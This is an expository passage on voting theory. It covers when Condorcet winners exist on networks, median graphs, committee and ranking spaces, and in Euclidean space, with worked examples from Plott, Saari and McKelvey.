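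Gur and colleagues also identify a family of networks, the strongly chordal graphs, in which every Weber point is a Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet winner always exists. The family includes trees and networks of clusters joined at single nodes, where each node is directly connected to every other node in its cluster. The triangle is the smallest cluster with a loop.

Another family is the bipartite Helly graphs. According to *ABC(T)-graphs* (Bénéteau, Chalopin and colleagues, 2022), Bandelt's *Networks with Condorcet solutions* (1985) and a 1987 paper by Bandelt, Dählmann and Schütte characterise these graphs using medians (Weber points), Condorcet vertices and plurality vertices. A network is bipartite if one can colour its nodes red and blue so that every road joins a red node to a blue one. For any node and distance, the nodes of one colour within that distance form a set. A bipartite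 network is a bipartite Helly graph if, whenever every two sets in a group of these sets overlap, some node belongs to all of them.

The ring with six stops fails this condition. If the stops at 0, 4 and 8 are red and the others blue, the red stops next to 2 are 0 and 4, those next to 6 are 4 and 8, and those next to 10 are 8 and 0. Any two of these sets share a stop, but no stop is in all three. Trees satisfy the condition, and so does a ring of four nodes. In a triangle, the node with the most voters always wins, but the triangle is not bipartite, so bipartite Helly graphs are not the only networks that guarantee a winner.

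### Voters who share an ideal point but disagree

On a network, a voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter prefers y to z whenever y lies on a shortest route from their ideal point to z. For example, a voter who would pass the mill on the way to the station prefers the mill to the station. Distance-based preferences always satisfy this condition, but they also determine how the voter ranks two places when neither is on the way to the other. A line of ten positions allows 512 single-peaked rankings without ties but only ten distance-based rankings, one for each ideal point.

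The proof that a separator z wins on a tree works for all single-peaked preferences, because it uses only the fact that, for any other option y, voters outside y's branch pass z on the way to y. In *Single-peaked orders on a tree* (1982), Demange proved that a winner exists for these preferences.

On the triangle, however, a Condorcet winner is not guaranteed. No node lies between the other two, so every ranking is single-peaked, including the three that form Condorcet's cycle.

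Buechel gives a subtler example, in which four villages sit at the corners of a square whose sides are roads of equal length. Ash and Dell are at opposite corners, so each is next to both Birch and Cedar. One voter lives in each village except Dell.

| Home | Ranking by distance | A single-peaked ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Ash, then Birch and Cedar equally, then Dell | Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dell |
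| Birch | Birch, then Ash and Dell equally, then Cedar | Birch, Dell, Ash, Cedar |
| Cedar | Cedar, then Ash and Dell equally, then Birch | Cedar, Dell, Ash, Birch |

If the voters rank villages by distance, Ash is the strict Condorcet winner. It beats Birch and Cedar by two votes to one and Dell by one vote to none, with two voters indifferent. With the rankings in the last column, the voters in Birch and Cedar prefer Dell to Ash, perhaps because the road to Dell is flatter, so Dell beats Ash by two votes to one. But Birch and Cedar each beat Dell, and Ash beats both of them, so every village loses to another.

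Buechel extends this construction to every network with a loop. One voter's ideal point is a node on the shortest loop, and the other two voters' ideal points are the neighbouring nodes on either side. Each of these two voters prefers the far side of the loop to the first voter's ideal point. If the loop has only three nodes, Condorcet's cycle provides the example. A network therefore guarantees a Condorcet winner for all single-peaked preferences only if it is a tree, even when the nodes are the only candidates.

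A Condorcet winner also no longer has to be a Weber point. If a new road directly connects Ash and Dell, and the voter in Ash now ranks Dell second while the other two rankings stay the same, Dell beats every other village by two votes to one. But Dell's total distance from the three voters is 3 roads, compared with 2 for Ash. Buechel proves that this cannot happen when the number of voters is odd and the network is a median graph, such as a tree or a grid. In a median graph, any three nodes have exactly one node that lies on shortest routes between each pair of them.

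Buechel considers distance-based preferences natural for physical locations, because transport costs rise with distance for everyone, but highly questionable for policies, because voters with the same ideal point may rank the extremes differently. On a line or a tree, the median wins regardless of these differences. On the square of villages, the same three ideal points produce a strict winner or none, depending on how two voters break a tie.

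## Grids, committees and rankings

If a library can go anywhere along the roads of a network with loops, some electorates have no Condorcet winner. A street grid has loops, but if people count distance in blocks, a Condorcet winner always exists when the library must stand at a crossing or when it can go anywhere on the map, including inside the blocks. This is because any three places on a grid have a single middle. Packages of yes/no decisions also have such a middle, but with three or more decisions that middle can lose a majority vote. Rankings of candidates may not have a middle.

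### Median spaces

A point m lies between x and y if going from x to y through m adds no distance, so that d(x, m) + d(m, y) = d(x, y). A median space is a metric space in which, for any three points x, y and z, exactly one point lies between x and y, between y and z, and between x and z. A median graph is a network whose nodes form a median space.

Trees qualify because the routes connecting any three places on a tree meet at one point, which is either a junction or one of the three places.

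Grids with city-block distance qualify because a point lies between two others exactly when each of its coordinates lies between the corresponding coordinates of the other two. The median of three numbers is the only number that lies between each pair of them, so taking the median in each coordinate gives the middle of three points. For example, the middle of (1, 5), (2, 1) and (4, 7) is (2, 5).

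Under the Hamming distance, packages of answers to yes/no questions form a hypercube. The middle of three packages gives the majority answer to each question. If three voters propose yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, the middle package is yes-yes-yes, which none of them proposed.

In other spaces, such as the triangle and the ring with six stops, some sets of three points have no middle. This also happens in the plane with Euclidean distance, because a point between two others is on the straight line joining them, and no point is on all three sides of a triangle. Some spaces have too many middles. If three villages each have a road to the same two towns, and there are no other roads, both towns lie between every pair of villages, so the villages have two middles.

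*Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* proves that a network is a median graph if and only if every three voters on it have a strict Condorcet winner among the nodes.

### Only the median point can win

The definition of the median point extends to more voters. Every road of a median graph splits the nodes into two sides, those closer to one end and those closer to the other, with no ties. If the number of voters is odd, one side of each split contains more than half the ideal points. The median point q is the node on the majority side of every split. Such a node exists because any two majority sides share at least one voter's ideal point, and in a median graph, sides that all overlap in pairs have a node in common. It is unique because any two nodes are on opposite sides of some split.

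On a tree, q is the separator. On a grid, each coordinate of q is the median of the voters' coordinates in that direction. On a hypercube, q combines the majority answers to each question.

The proof by Buechel that no other option can be a Condorcet winner has three steps:

1. Take any option x other than q. Let y be a neighbour of x on a shortest route from x to q.
2. The road between x and y splits the nodes in two. Since y is on the way to q, the point q is on y's side, and so are more than half the ideal points.
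3. For every voter on that side, y is on the way to x. These voters prefer y, so y beats x.

When all roads have the same length, whichever of two neighbouring nodes gets more votes has the smaller total distance to the voters, so the median point is also the only Weber point.

The proof is especially short for packages of answers, as Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. Any package with a minority answer loses to the same package with that answer reversed. This holds even if some questions count for more than others, as long as all voters weigh them in the same way.

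Buechel uses the result to extend Hotelling's and Downs's conclusion about competing parties. On a median graph, two candidates who want only to win votes must both be at the median point in any equilibrium. The conclusion partly holds when candidates care about policy rather than office. If a Condorcet winner exists and lies between the two candidates' ideal points, it is the outcome of every equilibrium.

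The proof rules out every option except q, but it does not show that q wins, because it compares only neighbouring options and q might still lose to an option farther away.

### City-block distance in the plane

In the plane, when distance is measured in city blocks and any point can be chosen, the median point always wins. Suppose five people live at (1, 5), (2, 1), (4, 7), (6, 3) and (9, 2), measured in blocks east and north of the town's south-west corner. The median first coordinate is 4 and the median second coordinate is 3, so the median point is (4, 3), where nobody lives. Its total distance to the five homes is 21 blocks.

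| Rival site | Votes for the rival | Votes for (4, 3) | Indifferent | Rival's total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.4, 3.6), the mean | 2 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
| (6, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| (5, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| (5, 4) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 23 |

To prove that a median point *m* never loses, suppose a rival is *a* blocks east and *b* blocks north of *m*, with *a* ≥ *b*. Rotating or reflecting the map covers every other case.

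At least half the voters do not live east of m. If a is larger than b, they all vote for m, because choosing the rival would add a blocks to their east–west journey and save them at most b blocks north–south. The rival therefore cannot win.

If a equals b, a voter can prefer the rival only if they live both east and north of m. Anyone else travels a blocks farther in one direction and saves at most a in the other. Voters who live neither east nor north of m all prefer m, and there are at least as many of them as there are north-eastern voters. This is because at most half the voters live east of m, while at least half do not live north of it. Removing the voters in both groups leaves the north-eastern voters in the first group and those who live neither east nor north of m in the second.

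The result also covers largest-coordinate distance, which in the plane is city-block distance on a map rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. The winner is then the point where x + y and x − y both take their median values. For the five homes these medians are 9 and 1, so the winner is (5, 4). This site beats (4, 3) by three votes to two under largest-coordinate distance but loses to it under city-block distance.

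De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that if the candidates come from a fixed list instead, even the best of them can lose a pairwise vote by up to three to one.

A similar rule holds on networks. Buechel reports that Bandelt and Barthélemy (1984) proved that on median graphs without a three-dimensional cube, the Condorcet winners are exactly the Weber points, so there is always at least one. A street grid contains squares but no cubes. The set of pairs that combine a site on a loop-free road network with one of several tax rates also contains no cubes. A town that votes on the site and the tax rate together will therefore always have a Condorcet winner, provided that residents rank the pairs by the sum of their two distances.

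### Three yes/no questions

A cube has one corner for each combination of answers to three yes/no questions. Bulteau and colleagues give the example of electing a committee of any size from three people, a, b and c. Two of the five voters want nobody elected, and the other three want {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} respectively.

Only two of the five voters want any given person, so the median point is the empty committee. But each of the three voters who want a two-person committee disagrees with the empty committee about two people and with {a, b, c} about only one, so {a, b, c} beats the empty committee by three votes to two.

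| Committee | Total distance to the voters | Vote against electing nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | – |
| Any one person | 7 | Loses 2 to 3 |
| Any two people | 8 | Loses 1 to 2, with two indifferent |
| All three | 9 | Wins 3 to 2 |

The full committee beats the empty one by three votes to two, even though it has the largest total distance from the voters' ideal points. The three voters who prefer it are each only one unit closer to it than to the empty committee, while the other two are each three units farther from it. No committee except the empty one could be a Condorcet winner, so there is none. The full committee loses by two votes to one to any committee of one person.

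The example works in any median graph that contains a cube. Five voters at the corresponding corners have the same median point, and a majority again prefers the opposite corner. So a median graph guarantees a Condorcet winner exactly when it contains no cube. The example also works in three-dimensional space with city-block distance, with voters at (0, 0, 0) twice, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* credits Clearwater and colleagues (2015) with a proof that any set of voters on a median graph has a Condorcet winner. That cannot be right for distance-based preferences, because these five voters have none.

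Ostrogorski's paradox occurs when the package of majority answers loses to some other package. Anscombe's paradox is the extreme case, in which the majority package loses to its exact opposite. Baharav and colleagues illustrate Anscombe's paradox with the same five ballots, except that every yes is a no. A voter comparing two packages can ignore the questions on which they agree, so the majority package loses to some rival exactly when there is a set of questions on which it would lose to its opposite.

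If the committee must have exactly k members, the argument about neighbours still holds, but the smallest possible change is to replace one member with an outsider. The margin in a vote on such a swap is the difference between the two people's numbers of supporters. A Condorcet winner must therefore consist of the k people with the most supporters. This committee also has the smallest total distance, and approval voting elects it.

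### When the majority answers do win

In the committee example, only 60 per cent of voters supported each majority answer. If at least 75 per cent support the majority answer on every question, the package of majority answers is always a Condorcet winner. Suppose a rival package differs from it on some set of questions. On average, voters agree with the majority answers on at least three quarters of that set. Anyone who does not prefer the majority package agrees with it on at most half of the set. If more than half the voters failed to prefer the majority package, the average would be below three quarters, even if all the other voters agreed with it on the whole set.

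Baharav and colleagues prove this for questions of unequal weight. They also study the single-switch condition, which Laffond and Lainé introduced. Voters' answers are single-switch if one can arrange the questions in a row, after rewording some so that yes becomes no if needed, so that each voter says yes to a run of questions at one end and no to the rest. For example, the questions could be about public programmes, ordered from those the left likes most to those the right likes most, with each voter supporting programmes from one end up to some point. When answers are single-switch and all voters give the questions the same weights, the package of majority answers is a Condorcet winner, however narrow the majorities.

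A set of ballots is single-switch unless it contains one of two small patterns, possibly with some ballots or questions reversed. The four different ballots in the committee example form one of these patterns. The condition is therefore easy to check, but a large set of random ballots almost never satisfies it.

When the majority package loses, a group can still adopt a package close to it. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) proves that some package always agrees with the majority on more than half the questions and does not lose to its own opposite. Such a package can be found quickly, but finding the one closest to the majority package is computationally hard. In the committee example, {a} is such a package. It differs from the empty committee on one person and beats its opposite, {b, c}, by four votes to one. It still loses to the empty committee, so the guarantee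 is much weaker than that of a Condorcet winner.

### Checking the median committee

With an odd number of voters, only one committee can be a Condorcet winner, and it can be found by counting supporters. Checking whether it wins is much harder, because n people can form 2ⁿ − 1 rival committees. Bulteau and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-hard. A method that always completed it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found such a method.

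Their proof starts from one of these problems, vertex cover, which asks whether a network has k stops such that every road has at least one of them at an end. The ring with six stops has such a set for k = 3, made up of every other stop, but not for k = 2, because each stop touches only two of the six roads. The proof turns the network into an election in which the median committee loses exactly when such a set exists.

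For k = 3 the election has eight candidates, namely the six stops and two dummies. There are thirteen voters:

- Each of the six roads has a voter, who wants the two stops at its ends.
- Six voters want just the two dummies.
- One voter wants all eight candidates.

Seven voters support each dummy and three support each stop, so the median committee consists of the two dummies. Six voters want exactly that committee, so a rival can beat it only by winning all seven of the other votes. The committee of three alternate stops does this. It contains one of the two stops that each road voter wants, so it is at distance 3 from that voter, while the dummies are at distance 4. The voter who wants everybody is at distance 5 from the three stops and 6 from the dummies.

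For k = 2 there is only one dummy, and it is the Condorcet winner. A rival needs at least two members to attract the voter who wants everybody. A rival with exactly two members attracts a road voter only if it includes a stop at one end of that road, and no two stops do this for all six roads. A rival with three or more members must include both ends of every road, which means all six stops, and a committee that large is farther from the road voters than the dummy.

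The same construction works for other networks, with extra details to handle ties. Baharav and colleagues reach the same result differently. They start with n voters and ask whether all of them would prefer some package to answering yes to everything, which is already a hard question. They then add n − 1 voters who want yes to everything, so a rival package needs the votes of all n original voters to win.

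Baharav and colleagues see an advantage in the difficulty of finding a package that would defeat the majority answers, because nobody can call a vote on a package they haven't found. This gives little protection to a small group, such as a council with ten questions, because a computer can immediately check all 1,023 rival packages.

### Rankings as options

Sometimes a group must choose an order, such as a list of priorities or a ranking of job applicants. The options are then rankings, and each voter's ideal point is the ranking they submit. A natural distance between two rankings is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one into the other, which equals the number of pairs whose order differs between them. The distance from abc to bca is 2, because a must move past b and then past c.

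A ranking is therefore a set of answers to questions such as "is a above b?", with one question for each pair of candidates. Three candidates give three questions and eight possible sets of answers, which are the corners of a cube. Two opposite corners are cycles, not rankings. One has a above b, b above c and c above a, and the other has all three reversed. Removing them leaves a ring of six rankings: abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb, and back to abc.

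The six rankings of a, b and c form the ring with six stops again. Three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab are at alternate stops, like the voters at 0, 4 and 8 kilometres, so every ranking loses to another by two votes to one. Majorities rank a above b, b above c and c above a, so the median point of the cube is one of the two corners that match no ranking.

There can be a Condorcet winner among the candidates even when there is none among the rankings. Suppose a fourth candidate, d, joins the election and the votes are dabc, dbca and dcab. All three voters rank d first, so d is the strict Condorcet winner among the candidates, but every ranking loses to another. A ranking that does not put d first loses to the same ranking with d moved up one place, and the rankings that put d first lose for the same reason as before.

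*On absolutely and simply popular rankings* (Kraiczy, Cseh and Manlove, 2021) shows that a winning ranking must agree with the majority on every pair of candidates. If there is a majority cycle, even among the least popular candidates, there is therefore no winning ranking.

There may be no winning ranking even when majority preferences between candidates contain no cycles, as a counterpart of the committee example shows. Suppose six candidates form three pairs, and all five voters rank both members of the first pair above the second pair, and both members of the second above the third. Two voters use the standard order within every pair, and each of the other three reverses a different two of the pairs. A majority of three to two then favours the standard order within each pair, and there are no cycles. But the ranking that reverses all three pairs beats the standard ranking by three to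 two, so no ranking wins. The candidate at the top of the standard ranking still beats every other candidate.

The eight rankings that keep the pairs in place form a cube. This agrees with the general theory in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015), which studies sets of rankings that never produce a majority cycle when voters choose from them. If the majority order also always belongs to the set, the rankings form a median graph, and every median graph corresponds to some such set. The majority order is then the median of the voters' rankings, but as on other median graphs, it may still lose a majority vote to another ranking in the set.

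With three voters and no cycles, the majority ranking always wins. Kraiczy and colleagues show that, with more voters, a ranking survives if at least three quarters of them agree with its order of every pair, and that no smaller share is enough. They prove this for a weaker kind of survival, in which a rival defeats the ranking only if more than half of all voters prefer the rival, counting indifferent voters in the total. The averaging argument for packages of answers also applies to rankings and gives the same result for ordinary majority votes. The two kinds of survival are equivalent for up to five voters but can differ for six.

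If more than two thirds of the voters agree with each majority decision, the majority order has no cycle, because a voter can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Exactly two thirds is not enough, since equal numbers of voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab produce this cycle. If three quarters agree with each decision, the majority order is also guaranteed to win.

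### The Kemeny ranking

A Weber point among rankings is a ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters. It is called a Kemeny ranking, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959. At least one always exists, and several may tie. Any winning ranking is a Kemeny ranking, and if there are no majority cycles, the Kemeny rankings are exactly those that agree with every majority.

Monjardet, in *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics*, gives an example with a cycle. Three voters submit cbad, two submit badc and two submit adcb. Majorities put c above b and b above a, each by five to two, but a above c by four to three. The Kemeny ranking is cbad:

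| Ranking | Distance from the three cbad voters | From the two badc voters | From the two adcb voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cbad | 0 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| badc | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

In a pairwise vote, however, badc beats cbad by four to three, since both groups of two prefer c at the bottom.

One can compute such totals from the pairwise votes alone. Each pair contributes the number of voters on the losing side, plus the margin if the ranking goes against the majority on that pair. The losing sides in the example add up to 12 votes. The ranking cbad goes against two majorities, a over c and d over c, each with a margin of 1, so its total is 14.

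A strict Condorcet winner among the candidates always comes first in a Kemeny ranking. If it did not, moving it up one place would lower the total distance to the voters' rankings by the margin by which it beats the candidate it passes. The Kemeny ranking itself may still lose a vote against another ranking.

Monjardet argues that this was Condorcet's own solution to the problem of cycles. Condorcet proposed dropping the majority decisions with the least support until the rest were consistent, but his wording is ambiguous for more than three candidates. Guilbaud, Young and Monjardet interpret him as wanting the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which is the Kemeny ranking. Young starts from Condorcet's belief that there is a true order of merit. If each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, greater than one half, the Kemeny ranking is the order most likely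 to be true. This argument supports using the Kemeny ranking for a jury assessing applicants more than for residents with conflicting interests.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with one or two voters, and computer scientists had long known that it is NP-hard with four voters or with any number from six upwards. In July, Madarasi (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that it is also NP-hard with three. Peters independently proved the same result with a reduction that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found. The difficulty comes from the number of candidates, since fifteen candidates allow more than a trillion rankings.

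Bulteau and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that deciding whether a winning ranking exists is NP-hard. Kraiczy and colleagues showed that a fast method of checking whether a given ranking wins among five voters would yield a fast method of finding a Kemeny ranking for three. Finding a Kemeny ranking for three voters is NP-hard, so there is no fast general method of checking a given ranking unless all NP problems have fast methods. The same holds for deciding whether any ranking wins, because with five voters only the majority order can win.

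### Legal texts

Bulteau and colleagues apply the two spaces together to legislation. Each citizen submits a draft, treated as a sequence of sentences. Adding or deleting a sentence adds 1 to the distance between two texts, and swapping two neighbouring sentences adds 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the number of sentences in the longest draft. Reversing a whole draft takes at most ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 swaps, which add less than 1/2 in total, so a voter cares about order only when two texts are equally good in content.

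The group therefore chooses in two stages, first electing a committee of sentences and then ranking the elected sentences. Keeping every sentence that a majority includes and putting them in a Kemeny order gives the smallest total distance. But either stage can leave the group without a Condorcet winner. For example, if two of five citizens submit an empty text and the other three each submit a different pair from the same three sentences, the only text that could win is the empty one, and it loses to a text with all three sentences.

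Distance is also a poorer guide to preferences here than it is for sites or tax rates. Deleting an exception to a rule counts as the same distance as deleting a courtesy in the preamble, and two sentences that each have majority support may contradict each other. Bulteau and colleagues acknowledge that their distance does not reflect meaning. They suggest that language-processing methods might provide one that does, and that voters could alternate between voting and discussion, revising their drafts between votes.

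## Euclidean space with free choice

If residents measure distance in a straight line instead of in blocks, a town may have no Condorcet winner. In the earlier example of five homes at (1, 5), (2, 1), (4, 7), (6, 3) and (9, 2), a site at (5, 3.5) beats the city-block winner, (4, 3), by three votes to two because it is closer to the last three homes. Every other site on the map also loses to at least one alternative.

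### The half-space test

Let x be a site and y a challenger. The points equally far from both form the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them, which is a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions, and a hyperplane in general. The voters who prefer y are those whose ideal points lie strictly on y's side of it. That region is called an open half-space, and it does not contain x.

A point x is therefore a Condorcet winner if and only if no open half-space that excludes x contains the ideal points of more than half the voters.

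Suppose first that an open half-space with x on its boundary contains more than half of the voters. Since there are finitely many voters, the nearest one inside the half-space is some positive distance from the boundary. A challenger placed a short enough step from x into the half-space, at right angles to the boundary, is therefore closer than x to all of these voters, so it beats x.

Suppose that some y beats x. Fewer than half of all voters may prefer y to x, because some may be indifferent. But a challenger halfway between x and y wins all of y's supporters and everyone who was indifferent between x and y. Together they are more than half of all voters, and they lie in an open half-space that excludes x. So it makes no difference here whether indifferent voters count in the total, although it did in the vote on the school emblem.

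Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, describes the same winners using convex hulls. The convex hull of a group of voters is the smallest convex region that contains them, such as the triangle between three homes. The Condorcet winners are the points in every majority's hull. If x is outside one of these hulls, a hyperplane separates x from that majority, and the half-space on the majority's side defeats x.

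A third version uses medians. A median hyperplane has at most half the voters strictly on either side. When the number of voters is odd, exactly one median hyperplane is perpendicular to each direction, and x is a Condorcet winner exactly when all of them pass through x. If one of them, M, misses x, fewer than half the voters are strictly on x's side of M. The rest, a majority, lie in an open half-space that excludes x, bounded by a parallel hyperplane between x and M. Conversely, if all the median hyperplanes pass through x, any open half-space that excludes x lies on one side of the median hyperplane parallel to its boundary, so it holds at most half the voters.

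A winner under straight-line distance must therefore be the median in every direction, while a city-block winner only has to be the median from east to west and from north to south. With an even number of voters, each direction can have a band of median hyperplanes instead of a single hyperplane, and a winner has to lie in every band.

### Plott's balance condition

For an odd number of voters, the test becomes a very demanding condition that the economist Charles Plott published in 1967 and that, Miller notes, Black and Newing had anticipated in 1951. If no two voters share an ideal point, x is a Condorcet winner exactly when it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that x lies on the line segment between the two ideal points in each pair.

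The proof for n voters in the plane is as follows.

1. Some voter's ideal point is x. Otherwise a line through x that misses every voter would have more than half of them on one side, since n is odd.
2. Draw a line through x and another voter. Let r voters be on this line on one side of x and s on the other side of x, and let a and b voters be to the left and right of the line. Turning the line slightly about x adds the r voters to the left and the s voters to the right. Neither side may now hold more than (n − 1)/2 voters, and together they hold n − 1, so a + r = (n − 1)/2. Turning the line the other way gives a + s = (n − 1)/2. Hence r = s, and the voters on the line form pairs.
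3. Conversely, if the voters form such pairs, an open half-plane that excludes x contains at most one member of each pair and does not contain the voter at x. It therefore holds at most (n − 1)/2 voters.

In more dimensions, the second step uses a hyperplane that contains the line and no voters outside it.

For example, the condition holds when one voter is at the centre of town and one voter is 10 kilometres away in each of the four compass directions. The centre is then the strict Condorcet winner. The condition depends only on the voters' directions from the centre, so the centre would still win if the northern voter moved 50 kilometres farther north.

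If several voters share the ideal point x, the other voters' ideal points can be less balanced around x and x can still win. When three of seven voters have x as their ideal point, x wins unless the ideal points of the other four are all on the same side of some line through x. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, by McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), extends Plott's condition to a continuous population. When voters rank options by distance, every cone of directions from x must contain as many voters as the opposite cone for x to win. A population spread evenly over a rectangle therefore has a winner at the centre, while one spread evenly over a triangle has none.

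Davis, DeGroot and Hinich proved in 1972 that if an odd number of voters satisfies Plott's condition with winner c, then y beats z exactly when y is closer to c. This is because the median hyperplane parallel to the bisector of y and z passes through c. If c is on y's side of the bisector, so is the whole hyperplane, and the voters on it or on its side away from the bisector form a majority for y. In the example with the four compass directions, a site 3 kilometres north of the centre beats one 4 kilometres east by three votes to two. The central voter could decide every vote alone with the same results, much as the middle voter could on a line.

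### Three, four and five voters

Three voters whose homes are not all on one line never have a Condorcet winner. The three lines through pairs of homes have no common point, so any site x is off at least one of them. Moving the library from x to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both voters who live on the line, and they outvote the third.

With four voters in the plane, there is always a winner, and one of two rules finds it:

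- If the four homes form a quadrilateral with no home inside the triangle of the other three, the winner is the point where the diagonals cross. An open half-plane that excludes this point contains at most one end of each diagonal, and so at most two voters.
- If one home is inside the triangle that the other three form, that home is the winner. An open half-plane that contains all three corners contains everything between them, so one that excludes the inner home holds at most two voters.

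Suppose four voters live at (0, 0), (8, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 8). The diagonals cross at (4, 4), and no other site can beat that point. It is not a strict Condorcet winner, because some sites tie with it. For example, the voters at (8, 0) and (10, 10) prefer (5, 4), and the other two prefer (4, 4).

Suppose five voters live at the corners of a regular pentagon, each 10 kilometres from its centre. Because the number of voters is odd, only a voter's home could be a Condorcet winner. But each corner loses to the centre by four votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. The centre also loses to some sites, even though it is the Weber point and the pentagon is symmetric around it. A site 3 kilometres from the centre towards any corner beats it by three votes to two, because it is closer to the voter at that corner and about 490 metres closer to each of the two neighbouring voters.

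If a sixth voter moves into the centre, the centre becomes a Condorcet winner. The challenger 3 kilometres away now ties, three to three, and no other challenger can do better, because an open half-plane that excludes the centre contains at most three of the pentagon's corners.

### What happens when a voter moves

On a plane, a small move by one voter can eliminate the Condorcet winner. In the town with a central voter and four others in the compass directions, suppose the northern voter moves 1 kilometre east, to (1, 10). The centre then loses by three votes to two to a site 500 metres east and 25 metres south of it. That site is about 500 metres closer for the eastern voter and about 12 metres closer for each of the northern and southern voters. No other site can become the winner, because no voter's home now lies between two pairs of others. Saari makes the same point with a similar arrangement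 of five voters.

An even smaller move would have been enough. If the northern voter moves only 100 metres, a site 50 metres east and 25 centimetres south of the centre wins. The northern and southern voters save about 12 centimetres each, so in practice they might not bother to vote for it.

After the move of 1 kilometre, the old winner, the centre, still beats every site more than 1 kilometre away. A challenger needs the votes of both the northern and southern voters. Their homes are almost opposite each other, and a short calculation shows that only sites less than 1 kilometre from the centre can attract both.

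With four voters, there is still a Condorcet winner after a small move, but its location shifts. If the home at (10, 10) moves to (10, 12), the crossing point moves from (4, 4) to about (3.6, 4.4). The six voters at the corners and centre of a pentagon can also all move a little, and the central voter's new home will be a Condorcet winner.

A counting argument explains why this depends on whether the number of voters is even. Suppose the winner x is one voter's ideal point in a space of k dimensions, and the other n − 1 voters' ideal points have no special alignment. A hyperplane through x can pass through k − 1 of these points, leaving at least (n − k)/2 on its fuller side. Tilting the hyperplane slightly can add all k − 1 to that side, for a total of at least (n + k)/2 − 1. This is more than half the voters if k is at least 3, so x cannot be the winner. If k is 2, the total is at least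 half. It can be exactly half when n is even, but when n is odd it must be a majority.

| Number of voters | On a line | In the plane | In three or more dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, at least 3 | Always a winner | Only with exact alignment | Only with exact alignment |
| 4 | Always a winner | Always a winner | Only with exact alignment |
| Even, at least 6 | Always a winner | Some electorates have a winner that survives small moves | Only with exact alignment |

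The entries in the table follow from a theorem by Saari, which also covers voting rules that require more than a simple majority. Norman Schofield first studied the question using singularity theory, a branch of geometry, and he and McKelvey published limits on the number of dimensions. Jeffrey Banks found an error that invalidated their proofs, and Saari established the correct limits in 1997. His limits apply to smooth preferences in general, and a corollary covers voters who rank options by Euclidean distance.

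Saari interprets the limits informally. To overturn a decision backed by a bare majority, the losing side has to win over one voter when the number of voters is odd and two when it is even. If each of these voters needs a separate issue to change sides, the limit is one dimension for an odd number of voters and two for an even number.

With three or more voters, only a negligible portion of voter sets has a winner in three or more dimensions, or in the plane when the number of voters is odd. Filtser and Filtser write that this holds in two or more dimensions, but it does not hold for even numbers of voters in the plane, where four voters always have a winner and larger groups sometimes do.

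### Dividing a budget

A division of a group's budget among several items is a point in Euclidean space. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so the last share follows from the others, and a budget with three items has two dimensions. Bulteau and colleagues let each voter propose a division, and they measure the distance between two divisions in a straight line.

In one example, one voter wants to spend all the money on beer, another wants to spend half on tea and half on cookies, and the last wants to divide it equally among all three. The last voter's ideal point lies on the line between the other two, so the equal division is the strict Condorcet winner. Simple proposals like these can line up exactly, even though points placed at random would not.

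Suppose the third voter changes to 30 per cent beer, 40 per cent tea and 30 per cent cookies. The three proposals now form a triangle, so there is no Condorcet winner. For instance, the third voter's proposal loses to 30 per cent beer, 35 per cent tea and 35 per cent cookies, which is closer to both other voters' proposals.

A budget does not offer completely free choice, because no item can receive a negative amount. Even so, an option x that fails the half-space test cannot be a Condorcet winner. If x lies outside the convex hull of some majority's ideal points, the point of the hull nearest to x is closer to each of those ideal points than x is. That point is also a permissible division, because it is a weighted average of divisions that the voters proposed.

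The results for moving voters therefore apply to budgets. With two items, the median division always wins. With three, whether a winner exists depends on the number of voters and how their proposals are arranged. With four or more items and at least three voters, a winner requires an exact alignment of the proposals. Bulteau and colleagues point out that one can quickly check whether a winner exists. For an odd number of voters with different proposals, it is enough to see, for each proposal, whether the others lie in opposite directions from it.

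### McKelvey's theorem

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that if voters rank options by Euclidean distance in two or more dimensions and there is no Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, live at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), with distances in kilometres. The library is at (3, 3), inside the triangle formed by their homes. Someone proposes the following sites in turn, and each replaces the previous one by two votes to one.

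| Site | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Voters who prefer it to the previous site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | – |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | B and C |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | A and B |
| (14, 3) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | B and C |
| (−13, 3) | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 | A and C |
| (6, 22) | 22.8 | 22.4 | 13.4 | B and C |
| (6, −21) | 21.8 | 21.4 | 31.6 | A and B |
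| (30, 3) | 30.1 | 20.2 | 30.8 | B and C |

After seven votes, the library is more than 20 kilometres from every voter. All three would now prefer the original site at (3, 3), so an eighth vote could return the library there and complete a cycle.

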